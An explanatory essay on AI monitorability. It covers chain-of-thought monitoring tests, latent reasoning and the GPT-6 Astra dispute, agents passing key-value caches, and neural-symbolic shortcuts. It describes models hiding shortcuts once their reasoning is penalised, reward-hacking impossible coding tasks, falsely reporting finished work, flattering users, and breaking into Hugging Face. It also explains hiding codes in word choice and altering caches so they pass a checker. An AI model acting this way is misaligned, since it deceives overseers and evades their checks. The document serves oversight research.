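Which kind of legibility is worth the tradeoffs depends on the question. An editor who wants to know whether a summary drew on medical or political ideas may need to see only the concepts. Someone checking whether a model follows a hidden rule would need to see the computation, because the rule could operate entirely inside the transformer and affect the output through concepts with harmless-sounding names.

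### A test that would settle the cost

A developer could test the concept layer by training three versions of an 8-billion-parameter model on the same data: one without the layer, one with Steerling's design, and one that predicts only through named concepts. The developer would repeat the experiment with 10 and 100 times as much computation and report how much more computation each legible version needed to match the ordinary one. All three should also go through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, since an advantage or handicap in predicting text may not carry over to a finished assistant.

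Steerling's main training run took about 161,000 hours of processor time. At an assumed $2 an hour, a run of that size would cost about $320,000. One with 100 times the computation would cost about $32 million, which a large AI company could easily afford.

People could check that the larger models stayed legible by predicting how a change to one concept would alter the output, and by using probes to look for leakage. If the version with only named concepts needed twice as much computation at every size, a hospital or government might well pay for it. If the multiple rose from 2 to 10 to 50 as the models grew, Steerling's small offset would mostly reflect its reliance on unnamed concepts and the residual.

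The most useful measurement for sparse models would be whether the 100- to 1,000-fold penalty grows or shrinks as the models get larger. Even a tenfold penalty would be hard for a company to accept in a product with millions of users, because it would apply every time the model ran.

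## Whether models will keep reasoning in words

Sparse models are readable, but they have drawbacks few companies would accept. By contrast, developers had today's language models reason in writing, known as chain of thought, because this made them more capable, and the text happened to be readable. It will probably stay informative only as long as models need it to work through problems, and measurements from 2026 suggest that they need it less than they did.

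### Why long reasoning passes through text

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which run each token through a fixed stack of layers. A layer can use what lower layers have computed for this token and earlier ones, but nothing flows from a high layer back to a low one. The model picks its next token at the top of the stack, and that token enters at the bottom on the next pass. If a result needs more processing than one pass allows, the model has to output it as text and take that text back in as input.

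Consider a puzzle: start with 37, square it, add 1, keep the last two digits, and do this nine times. The results are 70, 1, 2, 5, 26, 77, 30, 1 and 2. Suppose a model has enough layers for three rounds per pass and knows no shortcut. It must write down the 2 it reaches after three rounds and the 77 it reaches after six before it can get the answer. If a task has N steps that each depend on the last, and a model can do at most d of them per pass, the number of intermediate results it must write is at least

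N/d − 1

rounded up.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) bases its case for reading models' reasoning on this limit. The architecture guarantees only that the work passes through text, not that people can understand it. But models learn from human writing, so by default they use words roughly as people do. Developers also usually reward reasoning models only for their final answers, so the reasoning is under less pressure to look good and may include things a model would leave out of an answer.

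The same paper separates text that a model needs from text that it only tends to write. If the model were asked for only two rounds of the puzzle, it could finish in one pass. It might still write "70, then 1" out of habit, but a change in training could end that habit more easily than it could remove text the model needs. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much the success of reading models' reasoning so far has depended on each kind.

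Text that a model needs to reach its answer also passes the test of legibility by design that Gao and colleagues proposed. If someone changes the 77 the model wrote to 78, the last three rounds give 85, 26 and 77, so the answer should change from 2 to 77. If the answer stays the same, the model wasn't relying on the written number. Even text the model needs can be incomplete, because other relevant reasoning may never appear in it.

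### How OpenAI measured monitorability

Monitorability is how well an observer can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, text or internal state. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 tests of it, in which a second model, the monitor, reads a model's output and tries to identify something about its behavior. The score is

share of true cases flagged × share of other cases left alone

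A monitor that flags 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 5% of the others scores 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. One that flips a coin scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores zero.

The hard part is finding out what the model really did. Guan, Wang and colleagues used three methods in *Monitoring Monitorability*, the full paper on these tests. In one, experts listed every known way to solve certain mathematics and physics problems. A model that got the right answer had almost certainly used one of them, and the monitor had to find it in the text. In another, the model was given impossible coding tasks, so it could pass the checks only by cheating.

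The third method was to change the prompt and see whether the behavior changed. Suppose a model picks option D 25% of the time without a hint and 85% of the time when the prompt hints that D is correct. The hint accounts for at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or about 71%. A good monitor should detect the hint's influence in at least that share of the cases where the model sees the hint and picks D.

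Monitors given the models' reasoning did much better than monitors given only actions and answers, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Asking the models follow-up questions also helped, mainly because of the reasoning they wrote before answering. Scores were much lower in a test of whether models flattered users, and in another where a model could misbehave just by falsely reporting that it had finished a task. Such a lie takes little reasoning, so the model may not need to write any.

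The main monitor was GPT-5 Thinking, one of OpenAI's own models. The scores show that the text contained useful information, but not that a person could have followed it.

### The extra computation

OpenAI also found a way to make models easier to monitor. It trained a family of models whose pretraining computation varied by a factor of about 100, gave them all reinforcement learning on the same problems, and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. A small model that reasoned at length could nearly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. The small model is slightly less capable and uses more computation each time it runs, a tradeoff OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax".

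Computation per token is roughly proportional to a model's size. In an invented example, a model with 400 billion parameters writes 500 tokens to solve a problem, and one with 100 billion writes 4,000. The smaller model uses a quarter of the computation per token but writes eight times as many tokens, so it uses twice as much computation in total. It would probably also take longer to answer. The ratio would vary by task.

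This is far less than the 100- to 1,000-fold penalty for sparse models, and an operator could limit it to sensitive work. But the approach wouldn't help with tasks that require the largest model at full effort, because no smaller model could do them. The evidence is also thin, since OpenAI trained each model only once and tested capability on mathematics, science and coding, the same subjects it had used in training.

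### How better models came to need less text

As models improve, they can do more in each pass. In the puzzle, a model that had learned a shortcut might do nine rounds with the same layers that once did three, so it would no longer need to write anything down.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI measured what models can do without written reasoning and how well they can control what their reasoning contains. Gains in either ability make the written reasoning a less reliable guide to the model's thinking, though neither measures monitorability directly. Models did better without written reasoning when pretraining had given them lower perplexity, meaning less uncertainty about the next token. Some changes in architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text could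 increase models' control over their reasoning. The researchers conclude that reasoning will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

The perplexity result is the most troubling for legibility because lowering perplexity is the goal of pretraining. The reasoning text can therefore become less informative even if nobody chooses an opaque design.

The effect of reinforcement learning on monitorability seems to have changed. In 2025 OpenAI found that two of its largest training runs did not meaningfully reduce monitorability. But GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, gained more control over its reasoning during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary that quotes Astra's system card at length, reports that Astra successfully controlled 60.9% of its reasoning texts between 750 and 1,250 tokens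 long, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, similarly reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

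AISI tested models on mathematics problems without letting them write out their reasoning, and estimated how long each problem would take a strong competition student. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), reports that Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while the limit for previously tested models was about 6 minutes. These times measure difficulty, not how many sequential steps Astra computed. A student spends some of the 40 minutes recalling facts or trying several approaches, which a network can do in parallel. AISI had also warned that an earlier estimate for Astra might be too high because the model could have seen some of the problems in training.

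AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for behavior that requires long reasoning. Recent models were better than older ones at leaving out content when told to, but struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

### What happened when Google penalized the reasoning

Training can also reduce what models merely tend to write. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the drop could have been mistaken for better behavior. Google cites this as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

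The damage may depend on what developers penalize and how strongly. OpenAI also accidentally graded the reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 mini, during training. It found no clear reduction in monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

Google's accident complicates Stuhlmüller and Byun's proposal to supervise a system's process. If one network writes both the steps and the answer, rewarding steps that look good can teach it to leave out the ones that don't. Ought's programs were less exposed to this problem because later stages received only the written answers from earlier ones. Korbak and colleagues don't rule out supervising the reasoning, since a large improvement in a model's behavior might justify a small loss of monitorability.

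### Reasoning without words

Latent reasoning, sometimes called neuralese, is computation that a network does in its internal numbers without writing it out as words. All networks do some of it, but several newer designs allow much more.

The mildest is recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer. An ordinary transformer sends a token's activations through its layers once. A looped one works like this:

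1. The token enters and passes through a block of layers.
2. The activations that come out go back into the same block, without becoming a word.
3. After a set number of loops, the model picks its next token.

If F is the block and h the activations, each loop computes

h ← F(h)

The loops add depth without adding weights, so a smaller, cheaper model can do better. In the puzzle, looping the whole stack twice would let the model do six rounds per pass instead of three. It would still have to write down the 77, but not the first 2. Looping three times would let the model do all nine rounds without notes.

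Another design replaces written reasoning with continuous thoughts. The model feeds its final activations back in as the next input instead of picking a word, and it may repeat this many times before writing its answer. This could be more efficient than text. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information, while 4,000 activations stored at 16 bits each can hold 64,000 bits, though a network could use only a fraction of that.

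One obstacle has been that models needed worked examples to learn what such thoughts should contain. In *Learn Your Own Thoughts*, Gatmiry, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) trained models from correct answers alone, starting with easy problems and gradually making them harder. These models added long numbers, traced paths through networks and worked out whether a count was odd or even as well as or better than earlier models that had needed supervision of the intermediate steps. These tasks are much simpler than what a commercial assistant does.

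A third design still writes text but also carries a hidden state from one token to the next. In *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, 2026), the path through this hidden state gets longer with every token. The table shows the longest chain of layers that information can pass through in each design without becoming text, assuming a 50-layer stack.

| Design | What returns to the bottom of the stack | Longest chain without text |
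|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | The chosen token | 50 |
| Looped transformer, 4 loops | Activations, before each token | 50 × 4 = 200 |
| Continuous thoughts, 20 before the answer | Activations in place of tokens | 50 × 21 = 1,050 |
| Zhang's design, after 1,000 tokens | Hidden state alongside each token | 50 × 1,000 = 50,000 |

The argument from limited depth no longer applies in Zhang's design, so the model could write fluent English while doing most of its reasoning in the hidden state. Zhang has not yet shown that the design improves reasoning or runs efficiently. One difficulty is that a model with a hidden state must process the tokens of a passage in order during training, whereas an ordinary transformer can learn from all of them at once.

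### The dispute over Astra

On September 1, 2026, two days before OpenAI released Astra, *The Information* reported that the model used recurrent depth. Its source was an unnamed person with knowledge of Astra's development. The article said the technique would make less of a model's thinking visible, but that this wasn't necessarily a significant problem in Astra.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded within hours that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", the company's 2023 model. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) notes that Pachocki did not deny using recurrence. In *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026), OpenAI disputes *The Information*'s reporting and says that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that this was unintentional.

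OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirms that monitorability fell, meaning that Astra's reasoning reveals less than its predecessors' did. OpenAI rejects the claim that recurrent depth is mainly responsible. Tomek Korbak, who moved to OpenAI after co-writing the 2025 paper, attributes the drop to a jump in intelligence. Korbak says monitors that read both reasoning and actions still work reliably.

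Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that the change "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Greenblatt thought Astra's recurrence was probably limited but feared that OpenAI would extend it until the model reasoned almost entirely without words. After helping investigate an incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI library Hugging Face, Greenblatt said the investigators had relied heavily on the models' written reasoning to work out what happened.

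Others thought the alarm was excessive. A researcher known as xuan compared a little recurrence to adding more layers, which developers have always done, but said that about 100 passes per token would be different. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, at first called the news very bad, but after Pachocki's statement he described the increase in hidden depth as apparently minor.

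Pachocki's figure rules out extreme recurrence but not a substantial increase in depth. Doubling the depth could halve the number of notes a model has to write. The figure also uses GPT-4 as its baseline, so it doesn't show how much deeper Astra is than the model it replaced. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* estimates that general improvement alone would have brought Astra to between 5 and 9 minutes on AISI's test, compared with AISI's initial estimate of about 30. It treats the rest as unexplained and lists recurrent depth as one of several possible causes. The 5-to-9-minute estimate extends a trend from a few models, so it is weak evidence against OpenAI's explanation.

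If OpenAI is right about the cause, the outlook for written reasoning is worse, because a company can remove a loop but won't give up better pretraining. Pachocki (2026), *An Alien Mind*, the essay that followed the dispute, describes OpenAI's ability to rely on reading models' reasoning as "progressively diminishing". In the system card, OpenAI promises not to accept further losses beyond some limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it gives no number for the limit. Several people on both sides called for an agreement among companies to avoid a race toward unreadable models.

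### Training models to write more informative reasoning

Developers may be able to recover some of what they have lost. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. The measure is mutual information:

information = uncertainty about the output − uncertainty after reading the reasoning

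Suppose a model is equally likely to approve or refuse a request, which is one bit of uncertainty. If its reasoning makes one outcome 90% likely, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the reasoning supplied 0.53 bits of information. Reasoning that fits either outcome equally well supplies no information about which one will occur.

The researchers tried this on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, one of them because it had been trained to shorten its reasoning. Monitorability improved in all three. The method doesn't reward the model for satisfying a monitor, so it avoids the pressure that caused problems at Google. But it can't make a model depend on its written reasoning, and text can be informative about an output while still being hard for a person to read. Nobody has yet reported testing the method on a leading commercial model.

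### What would show that written reasoning is lasting

The best indicator is how the hardest problem a model can solve without writing compares with the hardest it can solve with writing. If both limits rise at the same rate, the most difficult tasks will still leave a written record. It would be worrying if the limit without writing rose faster. Another increase by the same factor as the one from 6 to 40 minutes would bring it to about four and a half hours. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) asks every leading company to publish this limit alongside its models' perplexity, as OpenAI has done. That would help outsiders see how much of the change comes from better pretraining.

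Companies could also publish, for each model, the length of the longest chain of layers that bypasses text. This figure doesn't depend on how a model behaves in a test, and it would have settled much of the argument over Astra.

Repeating OpenAI's monitorability tests on each new generation of models would show whether their written reasoning remains informative. The tests should compare equally capable models and report how much computation the more monitorable one needs. OpenAI released most of the test material in April 2026, as Guan, Wang and colleagues describe in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. But some companies show outsiders only summaries of their models' reasoning, so those companies would have to run the tests themselves. They would also need unpublished versions of the tests, since new models may train on the public ones.

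Researchers could edit a model's written reasoning to test whether the model still uses it. They could change one step, as with the 77 in the puzzle, and count how often the answer changes to match. They could also replace the reasoning with a faithful paraphrase before the model continues. If accuracy fell sharply, the original wording probably carried information that a human reader would miss.

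## Whether AI agents will keep talking to each other in human language

One reason for AI agents (models that carry out tasks using tools) to keep writing to each other in words is that models from different companies can all read English but share no internal format. They differ in the number and width of their layers and split text into different tokens. Even when two models store lists of numbers of the same length, the numbers can mean different things. These differences don't give a model a reason to keep its private reasoning in words.

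Text also helps engineers find mistakes. If a planning agent writes "use last year's prices" to a coding agent, an engineer who later finds wrong prices can search the messages for the instruction. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of alternatives to text, describes such messages as an audit log and a debugging tool. The survey also reviews eighteen works on agents that exchange internal numbers directly, which is faster but leaves nothing a person can read.

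### What the agent protocols make readable

Two open standards shape how agents communicate today. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, covers how an agent uses a tool such as a database. Developers download its software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in 2025, covers how one agent hands a task to another.

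Suppose a lender's agent uses the A2A protocol to ask a payroll company's agent to confirm an applicant's income. The lender can record the request, the task's progress from "submitted" to "completed", and the answer, say $52,000 a year. But the protocol treats the other agent as opaque, as Ghumare explains in *A2A v1.0* (2026), so the lender doesn't see its tools, memory, model or plan. If the payroll agent looked up someone else with the same name, the error might not show in the record. A2A messages can also contain raw bytes, so even a message that follows the standard may be unreadable.

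Neither readable messages nor a shared standard ensures that anyone keeps a log. The July 2026 version of MCP deprecates the protocol's own logging feature, though it will keep working for at least a year, according to the project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026). The Agentic AI Foundation, which now houses both protocols, points developers to general-purpose logging tools. Operators can keep equally good records with these tools, but they have to set them up. Under the MCP specification, a person should also always be able to refuse a tool call, according to the software vendor Zuplo. The option to refuse protects only against calls that someone looks at.

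### Two cases from 2017

Researchers saw agents drift away from human language before chatbots were common. *Deal or No Deal?* (2017) describes how researchers at Facebook trained agents to bargain over books, hats and balls that were worth different amounts to each side. The agents first learned to imitate human negotiators, then practiced against each other to get better deals. When both agents kept learning, their messages turned into repetitive strings such as "to me to me to me", because the reward depended on the deal, not the English. The researchers then kept one agent fixed as an imitator of people while the other learned. The paper lists more varied wording "without diverging from human language" as a goal for future work.

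The Facebook researchers changed the training because they wanted agents that could negotiate with people. News stories that summer wrongly claimed that the company had shut the agents down in alarm because they had invented a secret language. The garbled messages were a side effect of the reward, and nothing suggested that the agents were hiding a plan. But the drift was real, and it could happen again wherever developers train agents together and reward only the result.

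In the same year Andreas, Dragan and Klein tried to translate messages that had never been in words. Their paper, *Translating Neuralese* (2017), studied agents that had learned to send each other lists of numbers while playing simple games. No dictionary existed, so the researchers compared what a listener would conclude from each message. In simplified form, the translation of a numerical message z is the human phrase w that minimizes

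D( P(s | z), P(s | w) )

where s is the sender's situation and D measures how far apart two sets of beliefs are. Suppose a message in a driving game leaves the listener 90% sure that the other car is about to enter an intersection. If "I'm going" would leave the listener 88% sure and "I'm waiting" 5% sure, the translation is "I'm going". The method can choose only among phrases that people have used in the game, so it loses any part of a message that none of them expresses.

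### How agents exchange internal states

Most of the newer methods send a key-value cache. When a transformer processes text, each layer computes two lists of numbers for every token: a key, which helps determine how much later tokens draw on that token, and a value, which holds the information they draw from it. The model stores these lists in the cache so it doesn't have to process the same text again. A second copy of the model that receives the cache can continue as though it had processed the text.

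Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, built a system called LatentMAS around this idea. In one arrangement, four copies of a model act as planner, critic, refiner and solver:

1. The planner reads the question and reasons for up to 80 steps in continuous thoughts instead of words. A fixed calculation makes each thought resemble ordinary input before it goes back into the model.
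2. The system copies the planner's whole cache, including the entries from those steps, and places it in front of the critic's own cache.
3. The critic and refiner do the same in turn.
4. The solver writes the answer in words.

LatentMAS needs no extra training. On nine benchmarks in science, mathematics, medicine, common sense and coding, its accuracy averaged 14.6% higher than a single model's, but only 2.8% higher than that of the same four agents communicating in text. In a second arrangement, where specialists reported to a summarizer, the gain over text was 4.6%. LatentMAS ran about four times as fast as the text versions and wrote 71% to 84% fewer tokens.

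The results for Qwen3-14B on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K show where the gains came from:

| System | Accuracy | Tokens written | Time for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 83.7% | 1,118 | 536 seconds |
| Four agents using text | 93.8% | 3,324 | 3,729 seconds |
| LatentMAS | 95.2% | 644 | 1,952 seconds |

The text team already achieved about 10 of the 11.5 points that LatentMAS gained over a single model. LatentMAS was faster than the text team but much slower than the single model. LatentMAS also removes both the agents' written reasoning and their written messages, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. An agent that reasoned without words and then sent a one-line message might save nearly as much time.

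Cache-to-Cache connects different models, which LatentMAS doesn't do. Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, have both models read the same question and produce their own caches. Software matches up the two models' tokens and pairs their layers, starting from the last. For each layer n of the receiving model, a small trained network called a fuser then computes

new cacheₙ = own cacheₙ + Fₙ(own cacheₙ, sender's cache)

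A learned switch decides which layers get the addition. The receiving model writes its answer from the new cache, and neither model's weights change.

Fu and colleagues mostly tested very small models. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Qwen3-0.6B scored 41.0% alone, 49.5% with a written analysis from Qwen2.5-0.5B, and 54.5% when it received that model's cache instead. Answering a question took 1.00 seconds with text and 0.36 seconds with the cache. Across three sending models and four benchmarks, Cache-to-Cache beat text by 3.1 to 5.4 points on average.

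Much of that improvement came from training the fuser. With Qwen2.5-0.5B as the sender, the receiving model's average score rose from 37.0% to 48.0%. But it reached 46.4% when the sender was a second copy of the receiving model, which had no knowledge the receiver lacked. Using a different model as the sender therefore added only about 1.5 points. The text version had no comparable training, so the comparison was somewhat unfair to text.

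### Whether the receiver uses the message

An agent might do better after receiving a cache without using the cache's information about the problem. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested this by giving the receiver a cache from the wrong question. For Qwen3-8B using LatentMAS, accuracy on GSM8K was 93.7% with either the right or the wrong cache. On a medical exam, blanking the cache lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, but swapping in one from another question lowered it by only 0.4. The receiver evidently needed a normal-looking cache, but the cache didn't have to come from the same question.

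These receivers could also read the question and solve it themselves. To test communication directly, Cheng and colleagues gave the sender a list matching four made-up names to four made-up words, then asked the receiver which name went with a given word. With LatentMAS, Qwen3-8B answered every question correctly, compared with about 24% when the cache came from an irrelevant list. KVComm, which sends only some layers of the cache, scored about 32%. Cache-to-Cache scored about 23%, no better than guessing among four options, though the researchers tested it on only one released pair of models.

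So caches can carry private information, but they have no clear advantage over text. For Qwen3-8B, putting the list directly into the receiver's prompt gave 100%, the same as the cache. For Mistral-Nemo-12B, it gave nearly 100%, compared with 85% for the cache. Cheng and colleagues included this comparison only to check that the task was solvable. In a fair comparison, the sender would write its own message, which could leave something out.

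Harder problems may benefit more from latent messages. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) reports that a LatentMAS-style message raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 15 points on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. A message about a different problem raised it by 8.3 points, so the other 6.7 depended on the message being about the right problem. Qwen3-8B kept most of its gain with the wrong message.

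### Who would save by giving up text

The accuracy gains are small enough that speed is the better reason to switch. Liu gives a condition for when it pays:

time saved > setup time + (message size ÷ bandwidth) + time to align and insert the message

Whether agents save time by sending a cache instead of text depends partly on the speed of the link between them. For a 36-layer model that stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per layer for each token, a cache for 10,000 tokens is about 1.5 gigabytes, while a 400-token written message is about two kilobytes. If sending the cache saves 8 seconds of writing and rereading, it is well worth doing inside a data center with a link of 100 gigabits a second, where the transfer takes about 0.1 seconds. Text is faster between two companies with a link of 1 gigabit a second, because transferring the cache would take about 12 seconds.

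Companies have other reasons to keep having their agents communicate in text. Direct exchange requires access to the internals of both models, which most AI companies don't give customers. Each fuser works for one pair of models in one direction, so connecting ten models would take 90 fusers, and replacing one model would mean training 18 new ones. A cache is also poor evidence in a dispute over which firm's agent made a mistake.

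Fu and colleagues suggest that caches could improve privacy because the sender doesn't reveal its text, but that protection looks weak. In a synthetic test with four-billion-parameter models, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026, *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*) trained a small network that recovered a sender's private value from a cache 99.3% of the time.

A company that runs many copies of one model therefore has the strongest reason to abandon text, because it owns the weights, its machines are close together, and it pays for every token. Recent methods also make the switch easier. *Selective and Hybrid-State Communication for Latent Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes sending only selected parts of a cache. In *StateBridge*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) send only final-layer activations, which they align with a formula rather than by training.

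### Whether a human-language rule would work

During the dispute over GPT-6 Astra, people proposed an agreement among AI companies. Such an agreement could require agents to communicate in human language. This would change little for agents at different companies, which mostly use text already. Inside a company, it could mean giving up a large saving, and outsiders couldn't check compliance without inspecting the software that connects the models.

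The rule would also need to define communication carefully. Companies reuse caches to avoid processing the same document twice, and banning that would waste computation without making anything more readable. A rule about messages also wouldn't apply if a company trained one model to do the work of several agents. Liu describes research that moves a debate between agents into a single model.

Text that satisfies the rule can still become hard to follow. Agents that train together might shorten "income confirmed, employer has not replied" to "inc+ emp?" and later to "k7". To test for this, a regulator could have a model that never trained with the agents read each message and predict what the receiver will do. If its predictions get worse while the agents perform just as well, the agents have developed a private shorthand. Training against a fixed partner that uses ordinary English, as Facebook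 did, could help prevent this.

Ordinary-looking sentences could also carry a code. If a sender can choose between two equally natural wordings at 80 points in a message, it can hide 80 bits, enough for ten characters. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an Australian government framework, warns that monitoring may push agents toward secret codes when their goals conflict with the overseer's limits. Having a separate model paraphrase every message would scramble a code that depends on wording, but the paraphrase has to preserve names, figures and program code, which could also hide information. Paraphrasing also adds a model call to each message.

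A weaker rule would allow caches if each came with a written summary. Liu recommends such hybrids where strict auditing matters, but someone must check that the summary matches the cache. Wang and colleagues' network answered 16 factual questions from the cache and compared its answers with the sender's public statement. It caught 93.1% of substituted messages and raised false alarms on about 5% of honest ones. If one message in 1,000 were substituted, a company that checked 100,000 messages would get about 93 genuine alarms and 5,000 false ones.

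The check did much worse against an attacker who knew how it worked. In about 70% of cases, the researchers could change the cache by as little as 1% and make the receiving model give a chosen wrong answer while still passing the check. One reason is that the network reads a compressed version of the cache, so an attacker can hide changes in what the compression discards. Translation at this level can't replace a ban on sending caches, though it could help catch accidental mismatches.

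A text-only rule is still worth having for the most sensitive work. It greatly limits how much one agent can send another unseen, and it gives investigators something to read after an accident. The loss in efficiency would be greatest for large teams of identical agents, and the fourfold difference in speed for LatentMAS is a rough early estimate of that loss.

### Signs of a shift in deployed systems

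These experiments used open models with at most 14 billion parameters, and none examined a commercial product. A new message type for activations in A2A, or a cloud service that sold cache transfer between agents, would be early evidence of a shift toward agents sending each other information that never appears as text. Ordinary cache reuse wouldn't count, because the log would still contain the text behind the cache.

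An operator could measure this by replaying old tasks, giving the receiving agent only the logged text, and counting how often it makes the same decision as before. Suppose ordinary reruns, with everything the agent originally received, match 97% of the time. If text-only reruns match as often, the log contains what the agent needed, but if they match only 80% of the time, something outside the log is affecting its decisions. AI companies could publish both figures for their own teams of agents, where a shift away from human language is most likely to begin and outsiders are least able to see it.

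## Whether symbolic components make hybrid systems understandable

English messages can turn into private shorthand because words keep their meanings only by habit. The rules of arithmetic, logic and programming languages are fixed, so a system that reasons with them should be easier to follow. That is the appeal of neural-symbolic systems, which combine a trained network with explicit symbols, rules, programs or proofs. The network handles tasks people can't write rules for, such as recognizing objects in photographs, and the symbolic part does some or all of the reasoning.

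### Three ways to combine them

| Design | Example | What a person can read | What stays opaque |
|---|---|---|---|
| A network feeds a rule engine | A network looks for pedestrians and red lights, and a rule determines whether the car must stop | The reported objects, the rule and the decision | How the network recognized the objects |
| A network proposes steps and a checker verifies them | A network suggests the next line of a proof, and software tests whether it follows | Every accepted step | Why the network suggested it |
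| A network writes a program and a computer runs it | A chatbot writes code to total a year's invoices | The program and its output | Why the network wrote that program |

A rule engine can work with uncertain readings. In one common design, the probability of a decision is

P(decision | image) = Σ P(concepts | image)

where the sum runs over every combination of concepts that leads to the decision under the rules. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, use the example of a car that must stop for a red light or a pedestrian. Suppose the network gives a 90% probability to a red light and 20% to a pedestrian. If the two are independent, the chance that neither is there is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the car must stop with a probability of 92%.

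People can learn from reading the programs that neural networks write. In 2023 Google DeepMind used a language model to write programs that build large sets of points with no three in a line. When the researchers read a program for a related problem, they noticed an unexpected symmetry and used it to find a better solution.

### The case for hybrids

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for hybrids for decades. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he described a network trained to copy binary numbers using only even examples, which all end in 0. A person would see the rule and copy odd numbers too, but the network got their last digit wrong. The explicit rule "output = input" works for any number. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), he proposed combining learning with explicit knowledge and reasoning to make AI more reliable.

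Large networks have since become much better at reasoning than that example suggests. Timothy Gowers leads a group at Cambridge that tried to make computers prove theorems by studying how people do it. Gowers writes in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026) that language models can now prove interesting theorems without the group's insights, and that the group has had to accept the bitter lesson. Marcus has pointed out that leading models often write and run code, which makes them hybrids of a sort. But it is now hard to argue that good reasoning requires a symbolic engine that people designed.

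Hybrids could still be easier to understand. According to Marconato and colleagues, people can trace a hybrid's decision to named concepts, and developers can reuse those concepts in other tasks. Many hybrids also guarantee that their decisions follow the rules. Some don't, because they use the rules only to penalize the network during training. The trained network doesn't use them, so reading the rules doesn't show how it reached an answer.

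Tracing a decision to its concepts is useful only if the concepts mean what their names suggest, and training doesn't ensure that they do.

### Right sums from wrong digits

Suppose a network reads pictures of handwritten digits and passes its readings to a program that adds them. The developers train it on the correct totals, but never label the digits. They use only four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. If r(2) is the number the network reads when it sees a 2, and so on, training requires that

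r(0) + r(0) = 0

r(0) + r(1) = 1

r(2) + r(3) = 5

r(2) + r(4) = 6

The sums with a 0 in them force the network to read 0 and 1 correctly. That leaves two equations for the three other digits, which isn't enough. If the network can answer only with numbers from 0 to 4, three sets of readings fit:

| | Reads 0 as | Reads 1 as | Reads 2 as | Reads 3 as | Reads 4 as | Total for a new sum, 3 + 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
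| Intended | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Shortcut A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Shortcut B | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

All three get every training sum right. Marconato and colleagues call the wrong ones reasoning shortcuts, in which the system reaches accurate answers by attaching the wrong meanings to its concepts. A network that has learned shortcut A records the sum 2 + 4 as "3 + 3 = 6". The arithmetic is correct, and changing either 3 would change the total, so the record passes the test of legibility by design. But anyone who reads the symbols literally will be wrong about which digits the network was shown. Concept leakage is a milder fault because a leaky concept keeps its proper meaning but also carries extra information.

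Networks do learn such shortcuts. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) reports that several training methods often settled on an unintended reading of a similar set of sums. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) describes shortcut concepts that failed on new digits and on multiplication. Shortcut A would also fail on multiplication, since it turns 2 × 4 into 3 × 3 and gives 9 instead of 8.

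The driving rule has the same weakness. If the network confuses the two concepts, assigning 20% to the red light and 90% to the pedestrian, the probability of having to stop is still 92%. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries of this kind, where different concepts play the same role in the rules. The mistake becomes dangerous when the rules change. Marconato and colleagues imagine a new rule that lets a car proceed in an emergency if no pedestrian is in the road. A network that labels pedestrians as red lights would output a red light and no pedestrian, so the car would drive on.

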